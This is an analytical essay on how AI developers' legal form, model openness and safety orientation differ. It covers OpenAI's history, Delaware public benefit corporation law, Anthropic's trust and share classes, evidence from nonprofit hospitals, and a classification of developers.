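# Legal form, openness and safety orientation as separate properties of AI developers

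## Three properties that are often treated as one

AI developers are organisations that train AI models, especially the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. They differ in what kind of legal entity they are (legal form), how much of a model they release to the public (openness), and how highly they rank preventing harm in their stated purpose (safety orientation). Many developers don't combine these properties in the way people expect. People often treat the three as a single property, assuming that a nonprofit lab will also share its work and take care with it, and that a company selling access to a secret model will probably do neither. But DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France are ordinary for-profit companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, and both have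 put models online for anyone to download.

### The properties and their steps

Legal form determines who may take a developer's profits, who appoints its directors and who can sue to enforce its purpose. Most forms can be ranked by how strong a claim private owners have.

A nonprofit may earn money but may not distribute profits to owners. OpenAI began as one. Its certificate of incorporation, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, gave it no capital stock and committed any assets left at its dissolution to another charity or to a government. An intermediate form is a company that takes outside investment but remains under a nonprofit's control. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) describes the version that OpenAI set up in 2019. That company capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their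 investment and reserved any surplus for the nonprofit. Its operating agreement put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit".

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. In Delaware, they must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The directors may not ignore the public purpose, but they need not put it first. Ordinary companies, such as Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, have no such duty.

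Public bodies, such as state research institutes and public universities, have no private owners, like nonprofits, but they answer to a government, which a nonprofit need not do. So most of the legal forms can be ranked on a single scale, but not all. A developer can also combine forms, as OpenAI has done since October 2025 as a PBC controlled by a nonprofit foundation.

Openness is primarily a property of a model. People can use a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a partner, or not at all. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so outsiders can study what went into it and, with enough computing power, try to rebuild it. A developer may release small models openly and keep its best one closed, so its openness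 is best judged by its flagship, the most capable model it offers the public at the time.

Releases often fall between these steps, so Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, proposed in a paper to describe the openness of each component separately. Windows Central covered the paper in *Mozilla says openness in AI models and systems is the key*.

Safety orientation is the priority that a developer's founding or governing documents give to preventing harm from AI. The documents may rank safety first, include it as one aim among several, or omit it. LawZero (2025), the nonprofit laboratory that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montréal, described itself as "dedicated to prioritizing safety over commercial imperatives". OpenAI's Charter lists "long-term safety" as one of four principles, beside broadly distributed benefits, technical leadership and cooperation. When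 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became a benefit corporation in April 2023, its stated purpose was "a material positive impact on society and the environment", with no mention of the dangers of AI.

Drawing the boundaries takes judgement. In the same Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The promise would put safety above the organisation's own success, though only in that situation. Anthropic's corporate purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". This wording does not include "safety", though "responsible" plausibly covers much of the same meaning.

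A rating of safety orientation also needs a date, because a developer's stated mission can change. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its latest filing with the US tax authority, after using it in every earlier one. The rating must be based on documents alone. If it depended on how well a developer tests its models, it could not be used to study whether safety-oriented developers test their models better.

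### How OpenAI joined them

The habit of treating the properties as one owes much to OpenAI. On 11 December 2015 OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research company that would advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". The founders tied this goal to the legal form, saying that without the need for a financial return, researchers could "better focus on a positive human impact". They also tied it to openness, saying OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world.

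Safety was the least prominent of the three properties when OpenAI was founded. The founders wrote that human-level AI could do society great damage "if built or used incorrectly". In the copy of the announcement that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, they wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely", but on OpenAI's own site the sentence now ends at "possible". In the certificate of incorporation, which they had filed three days earlier, they promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" but did not mention safety. By August 2017, all three properties appeared together in OpenAI's California registration, where it called itself a nonprofit and wrote that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans and capabilities openly along the way.

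Altman argued that openness would make AI safer. In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he said that many AIs in many hands would stop the occasional bad actor, and that this was safer than having one AI vastly more powerful than everything else. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, thought openness would instead increase the danger. He imagined a race between a careful developer, who tests an AI for as long as necessary, and a careless one, who skips the testing. The careless developer is faster by default, so the careful one can win only by being ahead. Publishing removes that lead, because the careless developer can download the work and use it without testing. Alexander's argument assumes that AI will go from weak to overwhelmingly capable very quickly and that controlling it will be hard. He conceded that if progress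 is slow and control is easy, openness has the advantage of stopping any one group from using a monopoly on AI to gain too much power.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, made much the same argument in an email to Musk, in a passage Willison (2024) quotes. If a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, and capabilities take off suddenly, he argued, then "opensourcing everything" helps someone unscrupulous to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, and that sharing everything was the right short-term strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange while Musk was suing it, so it had an incentive to choose emails that helped its case. Still, the messages are fairly good evidence that two of the founders saw openness as temporary rather than as part of OpenAI's purpose.

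### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI warned in its 2018 Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The first prominent case came on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, impersonation and spam. It therefore withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code, and published a much smaller model with a technical paper. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the result, but it wanted to limit who might do so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

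The digital-rights group EFF took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate. Other developers made similar choices that year. OpenAI recorded in a follow-up that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had declined to release the large GPT-2 model, and that the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had held back the large versions of a similar model, GROVER.

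In May OpenAI named its policy "staged release". It would publish a family of models from smallest to largest, studying the effects of each before releasing the next. MIT Technology Review estimated that the first public version was about 8 per cent of the full model's size and the second about a quarter. Partners in AI and security research got the larger versions early.

Nine months after first announcing GPT-2, OpenAI released the full model with its weights, partly because the last increase in size had added little. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the medium model. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had adapted GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, a rate OpenAI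 considered too low for the detector to be used alone. Still, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

This evidence cannot show whether the caution did any good. Nobody knows what would have happened if the full model had been released in February, and the lack of misuse is equally consistent with the model being too unreliable to be much use to a propagandist. The episode is clearer evidence that openness and safety could conflict, even within the developer that had done most to join them. Within nine months, one organisation under one Charter moved the same model from closed to open-weight, having given concern about harm as its reason for starting closed. Its legal form was also changing that year, with the creation of a capped-profit company.

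### What people infer

The oldest inference is that a nonprofit's legal form makes it safer, because no owner profits from cutting corners. Altman told Levy that because OpenAI was not a for-profit company, it could focus on what was best for humanity rather than on enriching shareholders. LawZero says it chose its own form for the same reason, to be "insulated from market and government pressures". Within days of OpenAI's founding, the philosopher Patrick Lin objected, in remarks carried by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015), that removing a financial incentive does not remove the other ways for things to go wrong, and he asked who would get to define the good outcome.

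Nonprofits also need money. By its own account, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, while its leaders had come to think they would need billions of dollars a year. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, bases his case for nonprofits on accountability. He told Frazier that OpenAI had "a legally enforceable obligation to put the public's interest over profits". In his view, the intentions of the people in charge matter less than whether somebody can hold them to the organization's purpose.

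A second inference is that open developers are safer because outsiders can inspect their work. Its best-known expression is Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The signatories accepted that people can abuse openly available models, but replied that people can abuse proprietary ones too, and that public access and scrutiny make technology "safer, not more dangerous". They expected openness to help independent researchers study risks and harms, give regulators tools to monitor large systems, and make it easier for new developers to enter the field. Only the first two benefits involve inspection. Easier entry might bring in more responsible developers, but it could also bring in careless ones like the one Alexander describes.

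The statement contains no measurements, and some of its signatories had a stake in the issue. Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral both worked for companies that released model weights. Support for openness also came from people at nonprofits, including Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI.

Sutskever drew the opposite conclusion, that developers who take the danger seriously must keep their models closed. In a March 2023 interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said of OpenAI's early openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He reasoned that if AGI is going to be extremely potent, it makes no sense to give it away. Even if he is right, a closed developer is not necessarily a careful one. In a Stanford talk that spring, transcribed by STVP (2024), the university's entrepreneurship programme, Sutskever said that competition was the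 reason for closing models at the time, because capabilities were not yet high enough for safety to be the reason. He claimed that safety would eventually become the obvious reason.

The Mozilla signatories and Sutskever cannot both be fully right about the same model, so at least one of the assumed links between legal form, openness and safety orientation must be wrong. They could both be partly right if "openness" covers several things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a paper summarised in O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2016), thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good, while openness about source code and science might tighten the race between developers. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, likewise asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and noted that safety researchers disagreed among themselves.

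### What would count as an outcome

Checking these inferences means comparing the properties with something else that developers do.

Safety practices are the steps a developer takes to find and reduce risks, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards against misuse and internal checks before a release. They are separate from safety orientation because a developer's actions can differ from what it writes. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute compared what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI said in public with how their companies behaved, and concluded that stated commitments were "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

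Transparency is how much a developer discloses about its data, computing, models, tests and use. It is easy to confuse with openness. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) distinguishes open models, whose weights are public, from transparent companies, which tell the public significant things about their practices. It describes DeepSeek and Meta, both open-weight developers at the time, as "quite opaque".

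Responsiveness to outside oversight is how a developer deals with scrutiny from people it does not control, such as evaluators, regulators, courts and researchers. It includes whether the developer lets them in, answers their questions and changes anything as a result. As a small example, five of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute surveyed in 2026 answered. Open weights let researchers examine a model without asking anyone, which the institute calls "de facto deep access". But a developer can publish its weights and then ignore everything that researchers find, so this access belongs under openness.

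None of these outcomes is a fair test of a property it already includes. For example, someone might compare the overall grades in the institute's index to find out whether PBCs behave more safely than ordinary companies. One of the six domains behind those grades is governance and accountability, where reviewers consider, among other things, whether a company has legally binding commitments such as PBC status or a cap on investors' returns. Anthropic, a PBC, could therefore get a better overall grade than Meta even if the two tested their models equally well. Reviewers weigh the items within a domain as they see fit, so the credit for legal form can't be subtracted afterwards. A fairer comparison would use only the grades for risk assessment, where reviewers look at the tests a company has carried out.

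## What each legal form requires, and who can enforce it

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, preferred nonprofits because somebody can hold them to their purpose. How enforceable a developer's purpose is depends on who appoints its directors, what duty they owe, who may take the profits and who can sue. In the United States, the states write most of these rules. Delaware's rules matter most because OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations.

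### Nonprofits

A nonprofit has no owners to elect its directors. At many nonprofits, including the one that controls OpenAI, the sitting directors choose new ones. Directors have a duty to pursue the purpose stated in the founding documents. A charity can't distribute its profits, but US tax law lets it pay its researchers reasonable salaries and own a company that makes a profit. So people at a nonprofit may still cut corners to earn higher salaries, gain prestige or be first.

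The state attorney general is the main enforcer of a charity's legal obligations. Directors can usually sue as well, but donors usually can't unless they attached conditions to a gift. Members of the public can't sue either, even when the charity's stated purpose is to benefit everyone. The federal tax authority can withdraw the charity's tax exemption or penalise insiders who take too much money, but it doesn't generally oversee how developers test AI models.

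OpenAI's nonprofit answers to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. This constrains it because they can go to court without owning a stake. But Fried and Reiter, two Harvard legal scholars, note in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that Roberto Tallarita, another legal scholar, considers such offices too busy and understaffed to police nonprofit directors adequately.

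An attorney general may also have aims other than the charity's purpose. The Milton Hershey School Trust, which pays for a school for children from poor families, controls the chocolate maker Hershey. In 2002 the trustees planned to sell the trust's stake. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, thought the sale would hurt the local community and won a court order against it. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), estimate that blocking the sale cost the trust roughly $850 million.

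### Ordinary companies and public benefit corporations

In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors and take the profits. Delaware directors must put stockholders first, and Fried and Reiter read this as forbidding directors to put other goals ahead of profit. Directors can still pay for safety tests or delay a release if they think an accident would cost the company more, and courts rarely second-guess a business decision that unconflicted directors made in good faith. But they can't permanently give up profit and justify it only by the benefit to outsiders. If directors breach their duties, a stockholder with a single share can generally sue on the company's behalf.

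The rules vary by jurisdiction. Vermont law allows directors to consider employees, customers and the wider community. Mistral comes under French law, and DeepSeek under Chinese law.

A Delaware public benefit corporation follows the usual corporate rules except where the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter changes them. Stockholders still elect the directors and receive the profits. The main change is that section 362, *Public benefit corporation defined; contents of certificate of incorporation* (2021), requires directors to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

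The statute does not tell directors how to weigh profit against the other interests they must balance. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could give profit a third of the weight, or a fifth. By the same reasoning, they could give it nine tenths. A court will accept the balance if the directors were informed and had no personal stake, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve. Directors who fail this test will normally owe no damages if the charter contains a common protective clause and they had no conflict of interest, so there is little reason to sue.

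Delaware Statutes' *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* lets stockholders sue only if they hold, alone or together, at least 2 per cent of the company's shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, so at that price stockholders would have needed about $7.6 billion of its stock to sue while it was private. After a listing, $2 million of stock would be enough.

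People outside a public benefit corporation can't enforce the balancing requirement, because the company's public benefit purpose doesn't give its directors a duty to them. Someone injured by the company's product can sue for the injury, as they could with any other company.

Section 366 of Delaware's corporation law also requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, of how it has promoted its public benefit. The statement covers the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, relevant facts and the board's own assessment. The company need not hire an outside assessor or publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it. Since 2020, Delaware has let a simple majority of the voting shares end a company's PBC status unless its charter sets a higher threshold. xAI has given up its PBC status.

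A charter can require more than the statute does. Fried and Reiter report that directors of OpenAI's PBC must consider only the mission and ignore profit on safety and security matters, and that a committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company can veto the company's actions. Anthropic's charter has no such instruction, and its founders made a different addition instead.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

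Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it did not consider the PBC form enough, because the form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders". In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic's outside lawyers described the trust as the company's main innovation.

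The trust has up to five trustees. Anthropic picked the first group, and trustees now elect their successors for one-year terms after consulting the company. They own no Anthropic shares and do not share in its profits, as Anthropic stressed when the economist Ben Bernanke joined them in June 2026. A special class of share lets them elect directors. At first they could elect one of five directors, and this rose to four of seven as time passed and Anthropic raised money.

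Anthropic's trust has the same purposes as the company, so its trustees must weigh investors' returns along with the public benefit. Because the trust is not a charity, no attorney general supervises it as one does OpenAI's foundation. The public can't enforce its terms, but Fried and Reiter found that groups of Anthropic's stockholders can if they have held enough of the company for long enough.

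The trust's right to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors doesn't guarantee that it has a majority at any given time. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) counted three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other stockholders in early October. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since May, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie. Anthropic had published so little that careful readers could differ on which directors the trust had chosen. Fried and Reiter, whose list is from April, disagree with loops and count Amodei's sister and co-founder, Daniela, as one of the trust's choices.

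Until a charter amendment in September, certain decisions also needed the approval of either 61 per cent of the directors or the director whom preferred stockholders elected. Those decisions were listed in an agreement that Anthropic kept private. The trust could elect four of the seven directors, or 57 per cent, so its directors could not have made those decisions alone.

Anthropic then applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, describe the same division of power among five classes of stock.

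| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | General matters, one vote per share, up to 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
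| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including electing the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' 50.1 per cent decides general stockholder votes but only a minority of board seats. The trust fills the rest, so the founders don't control the board. The trustees can choose directors and give advice, but Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that under the filing they have no authority over daily management or strategy.

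Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each co-founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of it. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, which they could do without losing the special vote. If a majority of the founders can't agree how to use the special vote, it is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The special vote ends once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date.

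It is harder to establish whether anyone can overrule the trust. On the cover of both filings, Anthropic excludes the trust's board seats from the founders' general voting power, so the founders can't use that power to vote those directors out. But since the trust began, stockholders with a large enough supermajority of the votes have been able to change it without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority grows over time. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated summary to be read with some caution, puts the current threshold at 85 per cent of voting power. An earlier Longterm Wiki entry gives 75 per cent until November 2025, with an alternative route through majorities of the founders and preferred stockholders. loops found no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

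In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the registration statement, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together will be able to overrule the trust after the offering. This fits the filing's cover, according to which Class E shares give employees a vote only on certain limited matters. It is probably wrong to claim either that the founders can override the trust alone or that nobody can.

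If Mowshowitz is right, the offering would make the trust depend on the continued support of the people it is meant to check. Under the earlier arrangement, a large enough group of investors could end the trust. Anthropic warns people buying Class A shares that, under the new arrangement, they will generally be unable to affect any stockholder vote.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. One of its original members, Paul Christiano, had founded a research organisation to align AI with human intentions. The four trustees in October came from global health, national security policy, economics and physics. They may well judge safety questions sensibly, but would probably rely on others, including Anthropic's staff, to explain the technical ones.

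### The case against mission guardians

Critics of arrangements like Anthropic's usually expect the people protecting the mission to do too little, because the company needs investors' money. Fried and Reiter think these people may also do too much. They use the term "mission guardians" for those who can override investors and choose their own successors. A company can reward managers for profit, which it can measure, but nobody can measure benefit to humanity well enough to reward guardians for it. Guardians also answer to nobody, so they can pursue a mistaken idea of the mission and harm both the investors and the mission.

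Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where guardians could override investors for a purpose that conflicts sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board on which nine of the eleven directors would choose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, while the board looked after the social mission and the brand. For about twenty years the two sides kept their disagreements private. According to the board, its objection in 2008 persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont.

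In July 2021 the board of Ben & Jerry's decided, against the wishes of its parent company, Unilever, to end sales in the territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli producer's licence. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and the board and Unilever went to court. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli producer everything he needed to keep selling permanently in Israel and in the territories where the board had tried to end sales. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business.

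The permanent licence is good evidence that guardians can defeat their own aims. The fall in Unilever's value is weaker evidence, since a global company's share price moves for many reasons. Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott lay outside Ben & Jerry's historical social mission, which concerned matters such as sustainable farming and charitable giving. If so, part of the trouble was a mandate vague enough for the board to interpret too broadly, which a more careful charter might prevent. Fried is not a complete outsider, since he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

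Their second example is OpenAI's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. With two failures among three companies, they predict that few other companies will choose guardians whom investors can't dismiss. Three cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but the prediction is plausible because it only requires investors to fear a repeat.

Some companies controlled by a charity don't have this conflict. The Hershey trust needs the chocolate company's income to pay for its school, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation needs money from the Danish drug maker to fund research, so both charities benefit when investors do. At an AI developer, preventing harm may mean abandoning a profitable product. The conflict therefore comes more from the charity's purpose than from its legal control of the company.

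Fried and Reiter think the stockholders' power to end Anthropic's trust, which they call a "kill switch", helps explain why the company has avoided a similar crisis. They expect investors to hesitate before using it against directors who were preventing a real catastrophe, because the public or the government might object. Directors who behaved unreasonably would get no such protection. This argument is partly persuasive, but the investors judging what is unreasonable would be the ones losing money. The paper also predates the October filing. If founders and employees now hold this power, it protects outside investors much less than Fried and Reiter assumed, though it may still deter trustees from a reckless decision.

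Guardians inside the company who can refuse a dangerous project could be worth a good deal of lost profit. Shareholders can lose only what they put in, while a serious AI accident could injure people who never bought a share or used the product. Governments may also be slow to regulate a technology that changes this quickly. Fried and Reiter accept much of this argument. They say they do not know whether OpenAI's well-protected guardians are good for society, and they do not treat harm to investors as failure if the mission benefits.

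Their better objection is that if one developer's guardians stop a lucrative project, a competitor without guardians can take it up, and the people the guardians meant to protect would face the same danger. This is less of a worry when the careful developer is well ahead, or when the risk comes from a flaw in its own model.

### How employees and suppliers can weaken a mission

Guardians also have to deal with people they don't formally control. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, calls the most powerful of them "superstakeholders". Employees paid in shares lose money when the company gives up profit, and the most valuable employees can leave. Large suppliers of computing power can also withdraw, and an AI developer cannot train models without enormous amounts of it. The note concludes that a drift towards profit may be inevitable.

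Gad Weiss, another legal scholar whom Fried and Reiter cite, adds venture capitalists and founders to the list. Investors who release money in stages can ask for less attention to safety at each stage. A founder the company can't do without can resist the guardians even with no legal right to do so.

The events at OpenAI in 2023 support both arguments. The board took the kind of drastic action Fried and Reiter fear when it dismissed Altman, but he returned after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but in practice it couldn't do so and keep the company intact.

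Anthropic has reduced this kind of pressure in one way and perhaps increased it in another. Amazon and Google, which both supply it with computing power, mainly hold shares without votes. But Anthropic has roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, by Mowshowitz's estimate, so it has to keep its suppliers and lenders confident whether or not they can vote. The new employee shares also give votes to people whose wealth depends partly on the share price. Many of these employees may have joined because they care about safety, so they won't necessarily always vote for profit, but unlike the trustees, they have a financial stake in the company.

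The founders' pledges should weaken their personal interest in profit but won't remove it, because someone who plans to give shares to charity still has a reason to want them to be valuable. Fried and Reiter make the same point about OpenAI's foundation, whose directors can send more money to causes they favour when the company prospers.

### What happened in hospitals and nursing homes

AI has too few nonprofit developers for a statistical comparison, but health care has thousands of nonprofit and for-profit organisations doing nearly the same work. Patients also struggle to judge the quality of their care, so an owner can save money in ways they won't notice. These conditions make health care one of the better places to check whether removing owners makes an organisation more careful.

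*A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies comparing mortality rates of private for-profit and private not-for-profit hospitals* (P. J. Devereaux and colleagues, 2002) combined 15 observational studies covering more than 26,000 hospitals and 38 million patients. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death for adults was 2 per cent higher in for-profit hospitals (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 3.8 per cent), or about 102 deaths for every 100 among similar patients in nonprofit hospitals. The one adjusted study of newborns found a larger difference, 9.5 per cent.

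Later work cast doubt on the hospital result. In *Hospital ownership and quality of care*, Karen Eggleston and colleagues (2008) examined 31 observational studies and found that the relationship between ownership and quality varied with the data source, period and region. Pooled estimates also depended on which studies were included, partly because several had analysed the same hospitals.

The difference is clearer in nursing homes. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore et al., 2009) reviewed 82 studies. All statistically significant comparisons favoured nonprofits in 40 studies and for-profits in three, and the rest had mixed results. Nonprofit homes had 11 per cent more staffing, or better-qualified staff, and their residents had 9 per cent lower odds of pressure sores. They also used physical restraints less and had fewer deficiencies in official inspections,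 but those differences could be due to chance.

These results support the idea that nonprofits spend more on care that is expensive and hard to see, but they don't prove it, because facilities weren't randomly assigned to owners. A charity may open its hospital in a different kind of town or attract different staff.

The lesson for AI is fairly limited. A nursing home can pay for its daily work from fees, while a developer may need billions of dollars before its next model earns anything, which gives investors and suppliers more influence. Poor care injures a home's own residents, whose families may complain or move them, whereas a dangerous model might mainly injure people who aren't the developer's customers. A for-profit developer would then have one less reason to be careful. The gap between legal forms could therefore be larger in AI, but a race to build the strongest model could equally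 push nonprofits into the same shortcuts. The reviews also compared nonprofits with for-profits as a whole, so they offer no evidence about PBCs.

### What legal form should predict

PBC status by itself should make little difference to safety practices. It allows directors to sacrifice profit but doesn't require them to, and the people they might harm can't enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests. An ordinary company with cautious directors can do most of the same testing and justify it as good business. If Anthropic tests its models more thoroughly than Google DeepMind does, the beliefs of its founders and staff are a more likely reason than its directors' duty under Delaware law.

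Nonprofits should do somewhat better, mostly in costly work that outsiders can't easily see, such as the time spent testing a model before release. If the difference is as small as in health care, no one could detect it among a handful of AI developers. The difference should also shrink as a developer's computing bills grow. A small laboratory funded by grants has less reason to compromise than one that must raise another $10 billion, even if their founding documents are identical.

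Guardians, such as a board or trust, should matter mainly in rare emergencies. They may approve everything for years, either because they agree with management or because they have no real influence, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which. A yearly rating of ordinary safety work would therefore miss much of the good or harm they might do. A better test is to look at what happened when the guardians wanted to stop something profitable.

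Nonprofits should be slightly more responsive to outside oversight, since an attorney general can demand answers from them about their purpose. Legal form should predict very little about transparency. A charity's tax return covers its money and governance, and a public benefit corporation's statement goes to its stockholders, but neither has to describe a model's training data or test results. The public learned most of the details of Anthropic's voting arrangements when the company applied to sell shares, under disclosure rules that also apply to ordinary companies.

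## Developers in each of the eight combinations

Testing predictions about legal form requires developers that differ in legal form but match in openness and safety orientation. If each of these three properties has two values, there are eight possible combinations. At least one organisation comes close to fitting each combination, but for three of them every candidate is doubtful.

### Rules for placing a developer

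This section classifies each organisation as of a given date, because developers change. xAI registered in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023, became a benefit corporation a month later and gave up that status in May 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, it was still telling a court a year later that it was a benefit corporation. A developer's charter is therefore better evidence of its legal form than the developer's description of itself.

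This section groups nonprofits with public bodies and classes organisations with private owners as for-profit. Public benefit corporations (PBCs) count as for-profit and are marked as PBCs. A PBC controlled by a nonprofit, such as OpenAI, also counts as for-profit because investors hold shares in it.

This section counts a developer as open if anyone can download the weights of its flagship model, and as closed otherwise, even if it has released no model. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), writing in the Wisconsin Law Review, rightly argue that openness has many components and is not "all or nothing". For example, Ai2 publishes its training data and DeepSeek doesn't, but both count as open here. A finer scale would separate them, but there are so few developers that most of its levels would contain one or none.

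*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are out. So an open developer becomes closed only when it withholds the weights of its next flagship model.

A developer counts as safety-first if its founding or governing documents make preventing harm from AI its first or only aim. Where the governing documents are private or contain only standard legal wording, the classification has to rely on a founding statement, which is weaker evidence than a charter because nobody can enforce it.

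| Legal form | Flagship | Safety first? | Developers and dates | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit or public | Open | Yes | EleutherAI (2023) | Doubtful |
| Nonprofit or public | Open | No | Ai2 (2025), LAION (2022) | Good |
| Nonprofit or public | Closed | Yes | LawZero (2026), Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2018) | Good, but neither had released a model |
| Nonprofit or public | Closed | No | MITRE (2025) | Doubtful |
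| For-profit | Open | Yes | Z.ai (2026) | Doubtful |
| For-profit | Open | No | DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba, IBM, AI21 Labs (2025) | Good |
| For-profit | Closed | Yes | Anthropic* (2025), Safe Superintelligence (2026) | Good for Safe Superintelligence, arguable for Anthropic |
| For-profit | Closed | No | Midjourney, Google, Amazon, Writer, Mistral, xAI, OpenAI* (2025) | Good for most |

\* Public benefit corporation.

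For companies, 2025 means December 2025. That month, Stanford CRFM (2025), a university research centre that assesses transparency, listed one flagship model for each of 13 companies.

### The nonprofits

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 openly, and it became a nonprofit research institute in early 2023. It is clearly open, having released its Pythia models with copies saved during training and a record of the order of their training data. It also practised *science in the open*, holding all research discussion in public by default, according to *EleutherAI* (2022), a paper on its first years.

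EleutherAI's safety orientation is less clear. When it became a nonprofit, it described itself as focused on "interpretability, alignment, and ethics", meaning how models work inside, how to make them do what people intend, and what they ought to do. Its website still lists research on the interpretability and alignment of open models as its first aim. However, in *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, members recalled that alignment was not the primary focus at first. The aim could also come from a wish to let outsiders study large models, which is a different priority from preventing harm. It would be reasonable to group EleutherAI with Ai2.

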